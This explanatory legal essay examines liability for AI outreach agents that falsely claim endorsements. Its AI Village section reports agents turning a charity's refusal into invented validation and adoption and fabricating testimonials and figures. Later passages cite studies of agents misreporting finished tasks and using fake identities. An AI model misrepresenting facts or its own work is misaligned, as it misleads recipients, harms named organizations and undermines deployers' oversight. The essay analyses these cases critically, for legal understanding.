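# Legal liability when AI agents falsely claim endorsements or affiliations in outreach

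## How an AI agent comes to claim support nobody gave

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending emails or making calls, towards a goal without a person approving each step. Companies, charities and research projects use AI agents for outreach, to find possible customers, donors or partners and write to them. Some of these messages falsely state that an organization supports, uses or works with the sender. A salesperson who wrote such a statement would expose the employer to several legal claims, and the law on those is well developed. When an AI agent writes it, nobody at the company may have asked for the statement or known of it before it went out.

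In the United States, agency law helps determine who is treated as having made the false claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer-protection regulator, can act against deceptive commercial claims. The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets an organization sue over false suggestions that it approved something, and people who relied on the message may have claims for misrepresentation or under their contracts. These laws require proof of different facts, so how the false claim arose, what it asserted and who received it all matter.

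Each party's role also matters. The deployer is the person or organization that uses an AI agent for its own purposes. The model provider is the company that makes the underlying AI model and supplies it to others, as Anthropic does with Claude and OpenAI with GPT. Often a vendor builds a product, such as a sales-outreach tool, on a provider's model and sells it to deployers. The named organization is the one whose support or connection the message falsely claims, and the recipient is the person or organization that gets the message. Control over the agent is divided. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents with their own email accounts, that the provider shapes an agent's behavior through training and built-in constraints, while the person who sets the agent up shapes it through instruction files, permissions and settings.

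### The AI Village emails

The AI Village is an unusually well-documented case. In this project, the US non-profit Sage gives AI agents from several providers open-ended goals and publishes what they do. Each agent has its own computer, a Google account for email and documents, and access to the internet and a shared group chat. Sage built and ran the system, so it was the deployer, and there was no separate vendor.

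On October 20, 2025, Sage told the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025), the project's day-by-day summary, describes what they did. The agents spent the first week or so building web tools, including a screener that helps people find out which benefits they may qualify for. They planned to promote it on Reddit, but Reddit blocked them. On October 28, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro urged the agents in the chat to switch to emailing non-governmental organizations (NGOs), and by the end of that day they had written to more than 50.

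One NGO, the anti-hunger charity Heifer International, sent a real answer. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which the project published in November 2025, two Heifer representatives replied separately, one to Claude Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both explicitly refused. Opus 4.1 understood that it had been refused. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned in its chain of thought, the working text that a model writes before it acts, that Heifer's polite refusal showed the charity had "read and reviewed" the screener. It then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the screener, and that this was "social proof", the marketing term for evidence that other people already approve of a product. The follow-up emails of October 29 used Heifer as social proof, together with a "TODAY ONLY" deadline.

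The claim grew over dozens more emails. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the screener valuable. It told GiveDirectly, a charity that pays cash to poor households, that Heifer had tested the screener's loading speed, though another agent, OpenAI's o3, had run that test. One email identified the tester as Heifer's Senior Director. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the screener and claimed that one or two more NGOs were about to start using it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 attributed to Heifer a favorable remark about addiction recovery programs. Opus 4.1, which had correctly read the refusal it received, first mixed that refusal with Sonnet 4.5's version and later described the screener as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

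Tekofsky looked for an explanation in Opus 4.1's memory, a file of notes that the system inserts into every prompt. The file contained both the refusal and the "social proof" claim, but nothing that reconciled them. The chain of thought contained no stated intention to deceive or exaggerate either. Tekofsky calls the result doublethink and declines to call the emails lies. The file is legally interesting under either label, because a record of Heifer's refusal was in the deployer's own system, and the agent processed it each time it acted, while telling other charities the opposite.

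In November, the agents' next goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they also promoted by email. AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle* puts that campaign at 120 to 150 emails to healthcare, gaming, education and technology contacts. Tekofsky found that the emails tended to depart from the facts after the first five or ten, though nobody had misread a refusal this time. The game's analytics showed about 25 visitors, but Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organizations across the country had deployed it, and Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a classroom warm-up. Sonnet 3.7 made up teacher testimonials and engagement figures, and its chain of thought described the figures only as traction metrics "to demonstrate relevance".

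The Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to NGOs and game journalists in two weeks of outreach, and by Tekofsky's account the majority contained errors or fabrications. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. The day-by-day summaries do not fully match these figures. They mention a single refusal from Heifer and report that none of 60 emails to healthcare addresses bounced. Tekofsky's figures are safer to rely on, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summaries, which carry a warning about accuracy, and an email that does not bounce may still reach nobody.

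Two other models also sent outreach emails, seven each. OpenAI's GPT-5 treated Heifer the same way and made up further endorsements, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all truthful. Seven emails are too few to conclude much from this difference, since the Claude agents' puzzle emails also included accurate runs of about that length.

Sage took weeks to stop the unsolicited email. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reports that on Christmas Day the agents, by then instructed to do random acts of kindness, sent thank-you notes to well-known programmers. One of them, Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, objected strongly in public. On December 26 Sage changed the agents' prompt to forbid unsolicited emails. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, conceded that the change should probably have come when the agents started writing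 to organizations about poverty. They had started eight weeks before the change, and Sage's own site had described the invented endorsements five weeks before it.

Willison disagreed with Sage about what had gone wrong. He thought the agents were bound to make mistakes, and that the fault lay in letting them email strangers without human review. He also noticed that some people blamed Anthropic because the note to Pike was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Anthropic had supplied the model but had no part in running the experiment. Recipients of such emails may well complain first to the wrong company.

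### Where the false claims came from, and whether newer models still make them

The two campaigns suggest at least two ways an agent can come to claim a false endorsement. The Heifer emails began with a real reply from a charity, which an agent summarized more favorably than the reply warranted. The summary went into the group chat and into memory, other agents adopted it, and later emails built on it. The claims in the puzzle emails had no real event behind them. Persuasive emails normally say who else uses the product, and the agents seem to have made up whatever details suited that purpose. This second explanation is an inference from the emails and the remark about traction metrics, but it would explain why several Claude models made up similar claims without a common source.

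An AI agent may also claim false support because it loses track of which details it made up. OpenAI's o3 wrote no outreach emails in the Village, but it often made up plausible placeholders when it lacked information. The system regularly compressed o3's memory to save space, and the note that the data was fake tended to get lost. In an earlier goal, o3 produced a contact list of 93 people that did not exist, and the other agents spent more than eight hours on it. An invented client's name in a draft email could likewise come to be treated as real.

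False claims of support can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the invented NGO claims arose without human prompting. The project also reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent expressed an intent to fabricate something and then did it. Those cases involved fake web addresses and reports of actions that never took place. The review found no written plan to mislead charities about Heifer. However, it covered only summaries, so it may have missed some cases, and a model's working text is an imperfect record of what drives its output.

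The AI Village shows that agents with a goal, an email account and no reviewer can invent an organization's support without being asked to, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Tekofsky calls it an existence proof and warns against generalizing. Each model ran as a single instance with a single accumulated memory, so nobody can say whether a fresh copy of Sonnet 4.5 would have read Heifer's refusal the same way. The shared chat let one agent's error reach all the others, which would not happen at a company that runs a single agent. Newer models have since replaced all the models that wrote the emails. Tekofsky adds that such events could have been foreseen, though not how severe they would be, and a deployer who reads this in late 2026 has less excuse for being surprised by them than Sage had.

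Evidence on newer models is indirect. Tekofsky found the Village's agents of late 2025 more truthful than those of early 2025. In 2026, Sage came closest to a rerun by giving newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models the goal of raising money for charity. AI Village's *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) reports that the models aimed most of their promotion at other AI agents, so the run did not give them the same incentive to claim false support. The project also says that the real world does not allow neatly repeatable experiments.

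Laboratory studies show some of the behaviors that could lead an agent to claim support nobody gave. Shapira and colleagues had twenty researchers spend two weeks testing agents that ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. In several cases an agent reported a task as finished when the state of the computer contradicted the report, and unsafe practices passed from one agent to another. However, the researchers were trying to make the agents fail, and nobody had asked the agents to sell anything. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes a more controlled test of 11 agents, in which the experimenters broke tools or asked for files that were not available. The agents frequently guessed or simulated results and returned them with confidence, without mentioning the problem. Those false reports went to the agent's own user, who at least knew what the task was,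 while a charity that reads about Heifer in an email has no such background to check the claim against.

*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) found that AI merchants in an online marketplace freely fabricated statements to outsiders when doing so carried no penalty. AFP's *How AI model used fake identities to target real people* (2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which an Anthropic model created fake online identities and used them to email real people in an attempt to get malicious code approved. This differs greatly from sending a sales email, but it is evidence against assuming that newer models no longer mislead strangers when doing so serves a goal.

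### Kinds of false claim

A false endorsement is an untrue statement that someone approves, recommends, has tested or uses a product or cause. The email saying that Heifer's Senior Director had tested the screener is a clear example. False claims of approval by an official body also count. In another Village goal, Sage had to step in because its agents were about to mislead an experiment's participants about ethics board approval.

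Claims that an organization has adopted a product or is a customer are a kind of endorsement. "Heifer has adopted our tool" is a factual claim about what Heifer does, and readers infer approval from it. This claim is easy to check against Heifer's records, whereas "Heifer finds our tool valuable" can lead to a dispute over what some employee once said.

A false affiliation is an untrue claim that the sender is connected with, sponsored by or part of another organization. The NGO partnerships that the Claude agents invented are an example. A charity can use a company's software without endorsing the company, but calling the charity a partner suggests that it has assessed the company and accepted some shared responsibility. In practice, the wording is often vague enough to mean either use or partnership.

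An invented testimonial attributes made-up praise to a user, real or imaginary. When the supposed speaker belongs to a real organization, the testimonial also amounts to a false endorsement by that organization. The teachers in Sonnet 3.7's testimonials were not linked to any particular school, so no school could have complained, although a reader might have been misled just as much.

Finally, a sender may pose as the organization itself, and the recipient may think they are dealing with it directly. The Next Web's *Publishing professionals are becoming prime targets for impersonation* (2026) describes people who pretend to be literary agents and lists the signs, including free email addresses in place of the agency's own and slight misspellings in web addresses.

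A single message can combine several of these. The phrase about Heifer validating the tool and deploying it globally is a claim of both endorsement and adoption, and some readers would take it to mean partnership too.

An AI agent can lie about being human without falsely claiming anyone's support. Miller (2026), in *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information*, describes an exchange with the press contact of Aavegotchi, a cryptocurrency game company. Detailed answers arrived within ten seconds from "Alex Rivera", who insisted on being human, gave a phone number that nobody answered and then claimed to have stepped out for coffee. The bot misled Miller about being human, but it did speak for Aavegotchi and did not misuse the name of any outside organization.

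### The Movchan Agency's fake publicists

A similar case arose in public relations in 2026, but with people behind it. In *A PR Firm Is Using Fake Publicists With AI-Generated Headshots*, Harrison Dupré (2026) traced emails seeking press coverage for an app named RiseGuide. They came from a publicist called June Barton at a firm called VectorGuideHQ. Barton's photograph carried the watermark of a website that generates faces of nonexistent people, and the VectorGuideHQ web address led to the Movchan Agency, a PR company in the United Kingdom. RiseGuide was a real company and a client of Movchan's, so the pitch named the client truthfully but misrepresented who was promoting it.

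PRSA's *PR Firm Used AI-Generated Publicists to Pitch Journalists* (2026) reports that the agency's founder, Nadya Movchan, confirmed that 15 names used in emails to reporters were fabricated. The clients said they had not known. Some of the pitches worked, and one seems to have led to a story in the *New York Post*. In Tech.eu's *When AI starts pretending to be your PR team, it's a problem* (2026), Movchan explained that the agency's emails had started having trouble with spam filters, so it bought "pre-warmed" mailboxes as a stopgap. These are accounts with an established sending history, which filters are more likely to trust, and she said the seller had already attached names and pictures to them. This had supposedly happened a few months earlier, but journalists then found pitches from the fake publicists dating back to 2025.

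Even on the founder's account, people at the agency acquired the false identities and sent pitches under them, with AI-generated pictures as props. In the AI Village, by contrast, nobody at Sage chose the claim about Heifer or wanted it made. The same false statement can have different legal consequences depending on how it came to be made, because only some legal claims require that someone knew it was false or was reckless about its truth. The agency's clients hired an outside firm to speak for them and learned only later how it did so, which is close to the position of a company that buys an AI outreach tool and never looks at what it sends.

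No one has a good count of how common either practice is. Dimitri Masin, the chief executive of one of Movchan's clients, told Tech.eu that about 70 percent of the unsolicited emails he received were AI-generated outreach from fake identities, but that figure is only his impression of his own inbox.

### The Larkspur example

The AI Village emails would be a weak basis for a lawsuit because a non-profit sent them as part of a research project, most never arrived, and no NGO adopted the tool. The following hypothetical case adds the missing elements, chiefly a business and money.

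Larkspur, a for-profit company in the United States, sells a benefits-screening tool. It tells an AI agent to sign up 20 charities. The agent emails 200, and nobody at Larkspur reads the emails. In 40 of them, the agent states that a charity called Harbour Relief has validated the tool and is deploying it, although Harbour Relief had declined. In 10 of those 40, the statement is in the subject line. Three charities sign up, at $5,000 a year each.

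Larkspur is the deployer, Harbour Relief is the named organization, and the 200 charities are the recipients. The false statement contains a claim of endorsement ("validated") and a claim of adoption ("deploying"). The refusal makes both untrue, and makes it hard to argue that the agent merely overstated a friendly relationship. The statement is less clearly a claim of affiliation, because it does not describe Harbour Relief as Larkspur's partner or sponsor, though some charities might read it that way.

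The people at Larkspur did not write the claim, ask for it or know about it. But they set the agent its target, let it write to 200 strangers in the company's interest without checking any of the messages, and then took on customers. Harbour Relief's name is now attached to a product it turned down. Each of the three paying charities has a contract that pays Larkspur $5,000 a year, and would have to show what it read before signing and whether Harbour Relief's supposed support affected its decision.

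## Whose statement it is: agency law applied to software

Larkspur can argue that the claim about Harbour Relief was not its own statement, because no person at the company wrote it. If an employee had written the emails, agency law, the judge-made rules on when one person's words and acts count as another's, would quickly defeat that argument. American courts often take these rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published in 2006. The Restatement is not a statute, so a court may depart from it.

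### What a principal answers for

Under section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an agency relationship requires one person (the principal) to show that they want another person (the agent) to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent to consent. Suppose Larkspur had given the job to a salesperson named Dana, who sent the same 200 emails, with the same false statement in 40 of them.

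Dana has actual authority to do whatever she reasonably believes Larkspur wants, based on what it has told or shown her. This includes implied authority to use her judgment, because employers cannot spell everything out. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150 instead of by the postal service for $75. The assistant probably had authority to choose the more expensive service, because the boss set a deadline but no budget. Similarly, an instruction to sign up 20 charities lets Dana choose prospects and write pitches. It would not normally let her invent a customer, because she could not reasonably believe that Larkspur had agreed to a lie.

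Apparent authority is an agent's power to bind a principal when the principal's own conduct has led others to reasonably believe the agent was authorized. It can make Larkspur responsible even if Dana had no permission. Larkspur gave Dana a company email address and a sales job, so a charity could reasonably take her emails as coming from Larkspur. Under *4.6 Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, apparent agency can never arise solely from what the supposed agent does.

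That limit protects Harbour Relief. It did nothing to suggest that Dana spoke for it, so her emails cannot commit it to anything. Harbour Relief would have to be more careful if someone posed as Harbour Relief and made deals in its name. Under section 2.05, a person who knows that others wrongly believe a transaction is on that person's account, and takes no reasonable steps to correct them, can become liable to those who rely on the belief.

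Dana's knowledge can also count against Larkspur. Under section 5.03 of the Restatement, a principal has notice of facts that an agent knows or has reason to know, if they are material to the agent's duties. If Dana read Harbour Relief's refusal, Larkspur has notice of it, even if she told nobody. If Larkspur later learns what she wrote and approves it, Larkspur ratifies her act, which has the same effect as if she had been authorized from the start.

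Sections 7.03 to 7.08 cover torts, the civil wrongs for which a court can award damages. A principal is directly liable if it authorized or ratified the agent's wrongful conduct, if it was negligent in choosing, training or supervising the agent, or if it handed over a duty of care that the law does not let it delegate. A principal can also be vicariously liable, which means it is liable for the agent's wrong because of their relationship, even if the principal was not at fault. Employers are vicariously liable for torts that employees commit within the scope of their employment (section 7.07), and any principal is vicariously liable for torts that an agent commits with apparent authority (section 7.08), such as a misrepresentation to a customer. Dana was doing sales work when she lied about Harbour Relief, so Larkspur would have little chance of avoiding liability for her emails.

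### Why software is not an agent in law

The Restatement does not treat AI agents as agents in the legal sense. Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes a comment to section 1.04 under which a computer program cannot act as a principal or an agent. Programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". An agent must be a person, meaning an individual or entity able to hold rights and owe duties. A corporation qualifies because legislation gives it that capacity, but a dog does not, however independent it is. Powell notes that the Restatement cites one case in which a dog counted as a robber's dangerous weapon and another in which a dog could not be sued. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency, also excludes machines and programs, even when they serve as intermediaries.

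Desai and Riedl give two further reasons why agency law fits software poorly. An agent must consent to the relationship, and software cannot consent. Agency law also controls agents by penalizing those who commit misconduct, who may owe damages, lose wages or have to perform the contract themselves. Software has no money to lose, and the threat of a lawsuit does not deter it.

Powell thinks the exclusion is out of date. The Restatement's comment describes programs "at present", which in 2006 meant programs that followed fixed rules, and Powell distinguishes these from autonomous systems that respond to situations nobody anticipated. He would recognize such systems as persons, either directly or through a limited liability company that has no human members and that the software controls. The factual part of his argument is much stronger now, because an AI agent that decides what to write to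 200 charities is very different from the programs of 2006. But personhood would do little for the people harmed by the false claim, because the AI agent could not pay them and Larkspur could blame it as a separate wrongdoer.

Courts have shown no sign of taking up Powell's proposal. On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit ruled at an early stage of Amazon's case against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon's website for users. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking statute. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as calling the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers, and lifted the order against Perplexity. It also observed that there was little or no case law on responsibility for AI agents,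 and expressly left tort claims open. The decision supports treating an AI agent as a tool, but it does not settle who is liable when an agent sends a false email.

Two theories could still make Larkspur responsible. Under the instrument theory, the AI agent is a tool and its message is the deployer's own act. Under the employee theory, a court asks whether the deployer would be liable if a human employee had sent the message.

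### The instrument theory

A company that sends letters with a mail-merge program is responsible for their contents. Under the instrument theory, the same rule applies to AI agents. Larkspur decided to contact charities, gave the software a target and a mailbox, and switched it on, so the statements in the emails are Larkspur's.

When several companies had a hand in the software, one test is to ask whose errand the AI agent was running. Wu (2026) proposes this test in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* for disputes about access to websites, to decide between the user of an AI agent and the company that supplies it. It works reasonably well here too, since the agent was finding customers for Larkspur, and neither the model provider nor any vendor was pursuing a project of its own through those emails.

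Two statutes take this approach for contracts. They are the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has enacted, and the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000. Both use the term "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or responds to electronic messages without a person reviewing each step. That describes Larkspur's AI agent well, although an electronic agent is not an agent in the Restatement's sense. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and under the official comment, a person's acts include those of their electronic agent. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. Similarly, under E-SIGN, a contract does not lose its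 legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

These rules decide whether there is a contract and whom it binds, but they do not make anyone liable for a false statement. If the AI agent and a charity agreed by email on a $5,000 subscription, Larkspur could not escape the contract on the ground that no employee had seen it. Whether the charity can recover damages for the agent's false statement about Harbour Relief depends on tort law and other statutes. A court could still borrow the reasoning in UETA's official comment, which starts from the general principle that whoever employs a tool is responsible for its results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and expected courts to adapt.

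A harder problem is how much of what a machine does counts as its user's act. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* looks for a link between a person's deliberate conduct and the machine's specific act, and draws three factors from copyright cases and the Perplexity decision. The first is how specifically the person defined the goal and how far they left the means open. The second is whether someone built the system to produce the result that creates liability. The third is how far that result follows from ordinary, foreseeable use. Larkspur set a specific goal but left the wording entirely open. If the software was a general outreach tool, nobody built it to invent endorsements. Foreseeability counts most against Larkspur, since AI agents doing ordinary charity outreach had already invented a charity's support in 2025. However, these factors come from cases about which of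 two parties had copied or accessed something, and a false statement raises a somewhat different question.

The instrument theory also has a gap, because it treats the words as Larkspur's own without identifying a person who knew they were false. This is a serious obstacle to a fraud claim, which requires scienter, meaning knowledge that a statement is false or recklessness about whether it is. The gap does not matter where liability is strict, because strict liability does not depend on intent, knowledge or carelessness.

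### The employee theory

*AI Entities as AI Agents* (2021) argues that courts should apply respondeat superior, the rule that an employer is liable for its employees' torts, to AI by analogy. It prefers this analogy to ones with products, animals or "electronic persons" because the rule is familiar and gives victims a remedy. Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, reaches a similar conclusion by considering companies' incentives. A company that hires people to write for it is liable for their errors. If it could avoid that liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace careful people with careless software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's attempt to treat its chatbot as a separate legal entity.

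Parts of section 7.07 of the Restatement fit AI agents well. The section defines an employee as an agent whose principal has the right to control the manner and means of the work. A deployer writes the instructions, sets the permissions and can read every draft, which is more control than most managers have over their staff. The rule also covers unpaid work, so it applies even though nobody pays the software.

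The main difficulty is that vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's tort, and software owes no legal duties, so strictly it cannot have committed one. The employee theory therefore depends on a fiction, which is to ask whether the email would have been a tort if Dana had sent it. Section 7.04 of the Restatement uses a similar hypothetical. It makes a principal liable for authorized conduct that would be a tort if the principal had done it, even if the agent committed no tort, but it assumes that the agent is a person.

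The fiction also has to cover states of mind. Jones Walker, a law firm, summarizes an argument by the scholars Gervais and Nay, who call an AI system that acts like an agent without being one a "phantom agent". They point out that courts have always inferred intent from conduct, and that courts attribute it even to corporations, which have no minds. On this view, a court could treat the AI agent's emails as knowing lies if a person with the same information would have been lying by writing the same words. That would be a big step, because a corporation's knowledge normally comes from someone who works for it, and no person at Larkspur knew.

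### Where the two theories lead to different results

Suppose Larkspur had told its AI agent never to claim endorsements, and the agent claimed one anyway. Under the employee theory, the instruction helps Larkspur very little, because employees who break a rule while doing their job are usually still acting within the scope of their employment. In *Limpus v. London General Omnibus Company* (1862), an English court held a bus company responsible for a driver who blocked a rival's bus to win passengers, even though the company had forbidden it. Disobedience matters mainly between the employer and the employee, who breaches the duty under section 8.09 to follow lawful instructions.

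Under the instrument theory, Larkspur has a better argument. It can argue that the tool malfunctioned, and that the false sentence was no more its act than a crash is the act of a driver whose brakes fail without warning. If a court accepts this, the question becomes whether Larkspur was negligent, which depends on whether it tested that the instruction worked and whether anyone looked at the emails, which nobody did. But a court could reject the comparison with brakes, because Larkspur meant to send persuasive emails to 200 charities and did send them, and only part of the content was unintended.

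An employer is not liable when an employee goes off on a "frolic", or business of their own. Wu traces the idea to *Joel v. Morison*, an English case of 1834 that distinguished a frolic from a servant's errand. Section 7.07 excludes an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The exception clearly does not cover Larkspur's agent, which invented Harbour Relief's support to sell Larkspur's product. If the agent had instead stopped selling and used the mailbox to raise money for an unrelated cause, falsely saying that Harbour Relief supported it, Dana's employer would probably escape vicarious liability. For software, the test depends on a purpose that the agent may not have in any legal sense, and a deployer would have a strong incentive to describe a malfunction as a frolic.

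The instrument theory has no such exception, because a tool cannot have business of its own. Larkspur would have to argue that the fundraising emails were too remote from anything it set in motion, or that it had taken reasonable care. The instrument theory seems the better approach, because the employee theory would give a deployer its best defense when its software had gone furthest out of control.

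Suppose Harbour Relief's refusal is in the Larkspur agent's memory, as Heifer's refusal was in Opus 4.1's. Under the employee theory, the agent's memory corresponds to what Dana knows. The refusal is plainly material to telling other charities about Harbour Relief, so section 5.03 would impute notice of it to Larkspur. The exception for agents who act against their principal's interests would not apply, because this agent was trying to win Larkspur customers.

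If the AI agent is only a tool, its memory is a file on Larkspur's computers. A company does not know everything in its files, and a refusal that no employee has opened is more like an unread letter than a fact the company knows. But under section 15 of UETA, a message is received when it enters a system that the recipient uses for such messages, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. Receipt is not the same as knowledge, but it makes it hard for Larkspur to say that it had no way of finding out about the refusal. Larkspur also arranged for only software to read the replies. A court might regard that as careless or even reckless, which would matter a great deal in a fraud claim.

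### How scholars would resolve it

The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intention, people could escape it by using AI programs, which have none in the human sense. They would rely on objective standards, which courts already use in many areas. A court can attribute an intention to someone based on how they acted, or ask whether they behaved as a reasonable person would. In Larkspur's case, a court would ask whether a reasonable company would have let the software write to 200 charities with nobody checking, and would not need to decide what the software meant by "validated". This approach is weaker when a legal claim requires actual knowledge or recklessness, because a court cannot accept carelessness instead merely because the speaker used software.

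Desai and Riedl doubt that agency law is the right tool for managing AI agents. They would use it to identify harms, then prevent those harms through engineering. An AI agent can buy something online only if the seller's system accepts the order, so the interface between the two systems can enforce limits on price, identity and authority. This is a good solution for shopping, their main example, but a poor one for outreach emails. A charity's mail server may filter spam, but it does not check whether Harbour Relief really uses the product.

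They also rely on training that makes models helpful, honest and harmless. An earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), discusses the "errant tool problem", in which an AI agent exceeds its user's wishes, for example by spending $31.43 on a dozen eggs. Riedl and Desai expected that an agent with a harmless goal would become increasingly unlikely to carry out a plan that overtly harms anyone. The AI Village emails are evidence against relying on this, since an anti-poverty goal led several models to misuse a charity's name. Riedl and Desai would also train agents to be loyal to the user and to disclose whom they work for. Neither would have prevented the Larkspur emails, because the agent was already serving Larkspur's sales target faithfully and the charities knew whom it was writing for.

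Schneier would have the law treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. The Restatement requires an agent to be a person, so this doesn't describe existing doctrine, but as a proposal it depends on who chose to use the software and who benefits, not on what the software is. An older article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, went further and argued that sophisticated programs should have the legal status of agents. Its stated aim was to protect the people who use and deal with programs by making the well-developed law of principals and agents available to them. Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* would also start from agency law, but adapt it case by case in a new kind of court or arbitration body.

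Lee's *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* notes that many people find agency law an intuitive framework for AI agents, while many others doubt that it fits. A real employee has one boss, or at least knows who the bosses are, whereas an AI agent's behavior depends partly on a model provider's training, which Larkspur cannot inspect or change. Any proposal that places responsibility on the deployer might therefore seem unfair, because Larkspur would pay for a defect that only the provider could fix. But even if Larkspur is liable to the charities, it may be able to recover from its suppliers, and in *Mobley v. Workday* a federal court allowed a claim to proceed against a software vendor as the agent of its customers. The charities should not have to work out which company's contribution caused the false sentence before they can sue anyone. For ordinary outreach emails, then, the instrument theory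 seems the safer foundation, because it follows existing doctrine and doesn't require a court to treat software as an employee.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has ruled out one version of Larkspur's argument by statute. Assembly Bill 316 became law on October 13, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and added section 1714.46 to the California Civil Code, effective January 1, 2026. If a plaintiff blames an AI system for an injury, a defendant who built, altered or used the system cannot argue in defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

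The bill's wording covers any use of AI, and its definition of artificial intelligence, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, clearly includes an outreach agent. The bill was not aimed at sales emails, though. In a statement from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's sponsor mentioned cases in which AI had encouraged children to harm themselves.

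Baker Botts, a law firm, describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted. It removes a defense without creating a new claim, so a plaintiff must still prove every element of an existing claim. Under the section, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defense, including evidence on causation, foreseeability, and whether someone else was partly at fault. The California Legislature (2025) clarified the effect on defenses and evidence when it amended the bill on September 2, shortly before passing it.

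In a California case, Larkspur could not defend itself by arguing that the AI agent acted on its own. It could still argue that a charity never read the false statement or would have signed up anyway, and it could blame the vendor or the model provider for part of the harm. It could also argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but not simply because nobody could have predicted that particular sentence about Harbour Relief. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that foreseeability concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. By the end of 2025, invented claims of support were a known kind of error in unsupervised AI outreach.

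The statute leaves some room for dispute about knowledge. If a claim requires scienter, Larkspur can argue that none of its people knew the statement was false. This denies something the plaintiff has to prove, whereas the forbidden defense is that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A plaintiff could reply that the two arguments are the same. The text favors Larkspur here, because it does not mention knowledge or intent or attribute the AI's information to anyone.

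### Larkspur, before and after it finds out

On the current facts, Larkspur is responsible for the 40 emails under both theories. Under the instrument theory, the emails are Larkspur's own commercial messages, sent for its own purposes, and the AI agent disobeyed no instructions. Under the employee theory, inventing a satisfied customer to make a sale falls within the scope of a sales job. Larkspur could also be directly liable for carelessness because it let 200 emails go out unread. The theories differ mainly on knowledge. Under the employee theory, a court can impute to Larkspur knowledge of Harbour Relief's refusal. Under the instrument theory, the charities must show by other means that Larkspur knew or was reckless.

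Suppose one of the three paying charities asks Larkspur how Harbour Relief is getting on with the tool. A manager searches the sent emails and finds the false statement and the refusal. The manager decides to say nothing, and Larkspur keeps collecting $15,000 a year.

Ratification requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve the acts, with full knowledge of the relevant events, according to the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*. So Larkspur did not ratify anything while it was ignorant, even though it was already taking the charities' money. That changes once the manager knows, because under the traditional rule stated in Page's *The Law Of Contracts*, a party who keeps the benefits of an unauthorized contract with full knowledge of the material facts ratifies it. Larkspur also cannot rule out ratification by telling the manager to stop searching. Under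 the comments to section 4.06 of the Restatement, someone who has reason to investigate and approves without doing so can still ratify.

Ratification raises its own technical problem when the actor is software. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency* summarizes a case in which a consumer sued several companies over an unlawful marketing text another firm had sent. The court applied the rule that a company cannot ratify the act of someone who was neither its agent nor claiming to be. An AI agent cannot be Larkspur's agent in law, but it did send the emails in Larkspur's name, which may be enough. If a court thought that a tool cannot claim to act for anyone, it would have little reason not to treat the emails as Larkspur's own acts, which Larkspur would not need to ratify. Ratification would matter most if Larkspur had forbidden false endorsements and a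 court had accepted that the emails were a malfunction. Larkspur would lose much of the benefit of that argument by knowingly keeping the contracts.

Keeping the contracts also removes Larkspur's best argument on scienter, at least for what happens next. The manager is human, so the manager's knowledge can be attributed to the company under either theory without a legal fiction. That knowledge does not prove that Larkspur knew the statement was false when the emails went out. But Larkspur now knows that its customers may be paying because of a false statement, and its silence is a person's decision. If Larkspur tells customers the truth and offers to release them from the contracts before taking another payment, it will be in a much better position to deny that it approved the emails.

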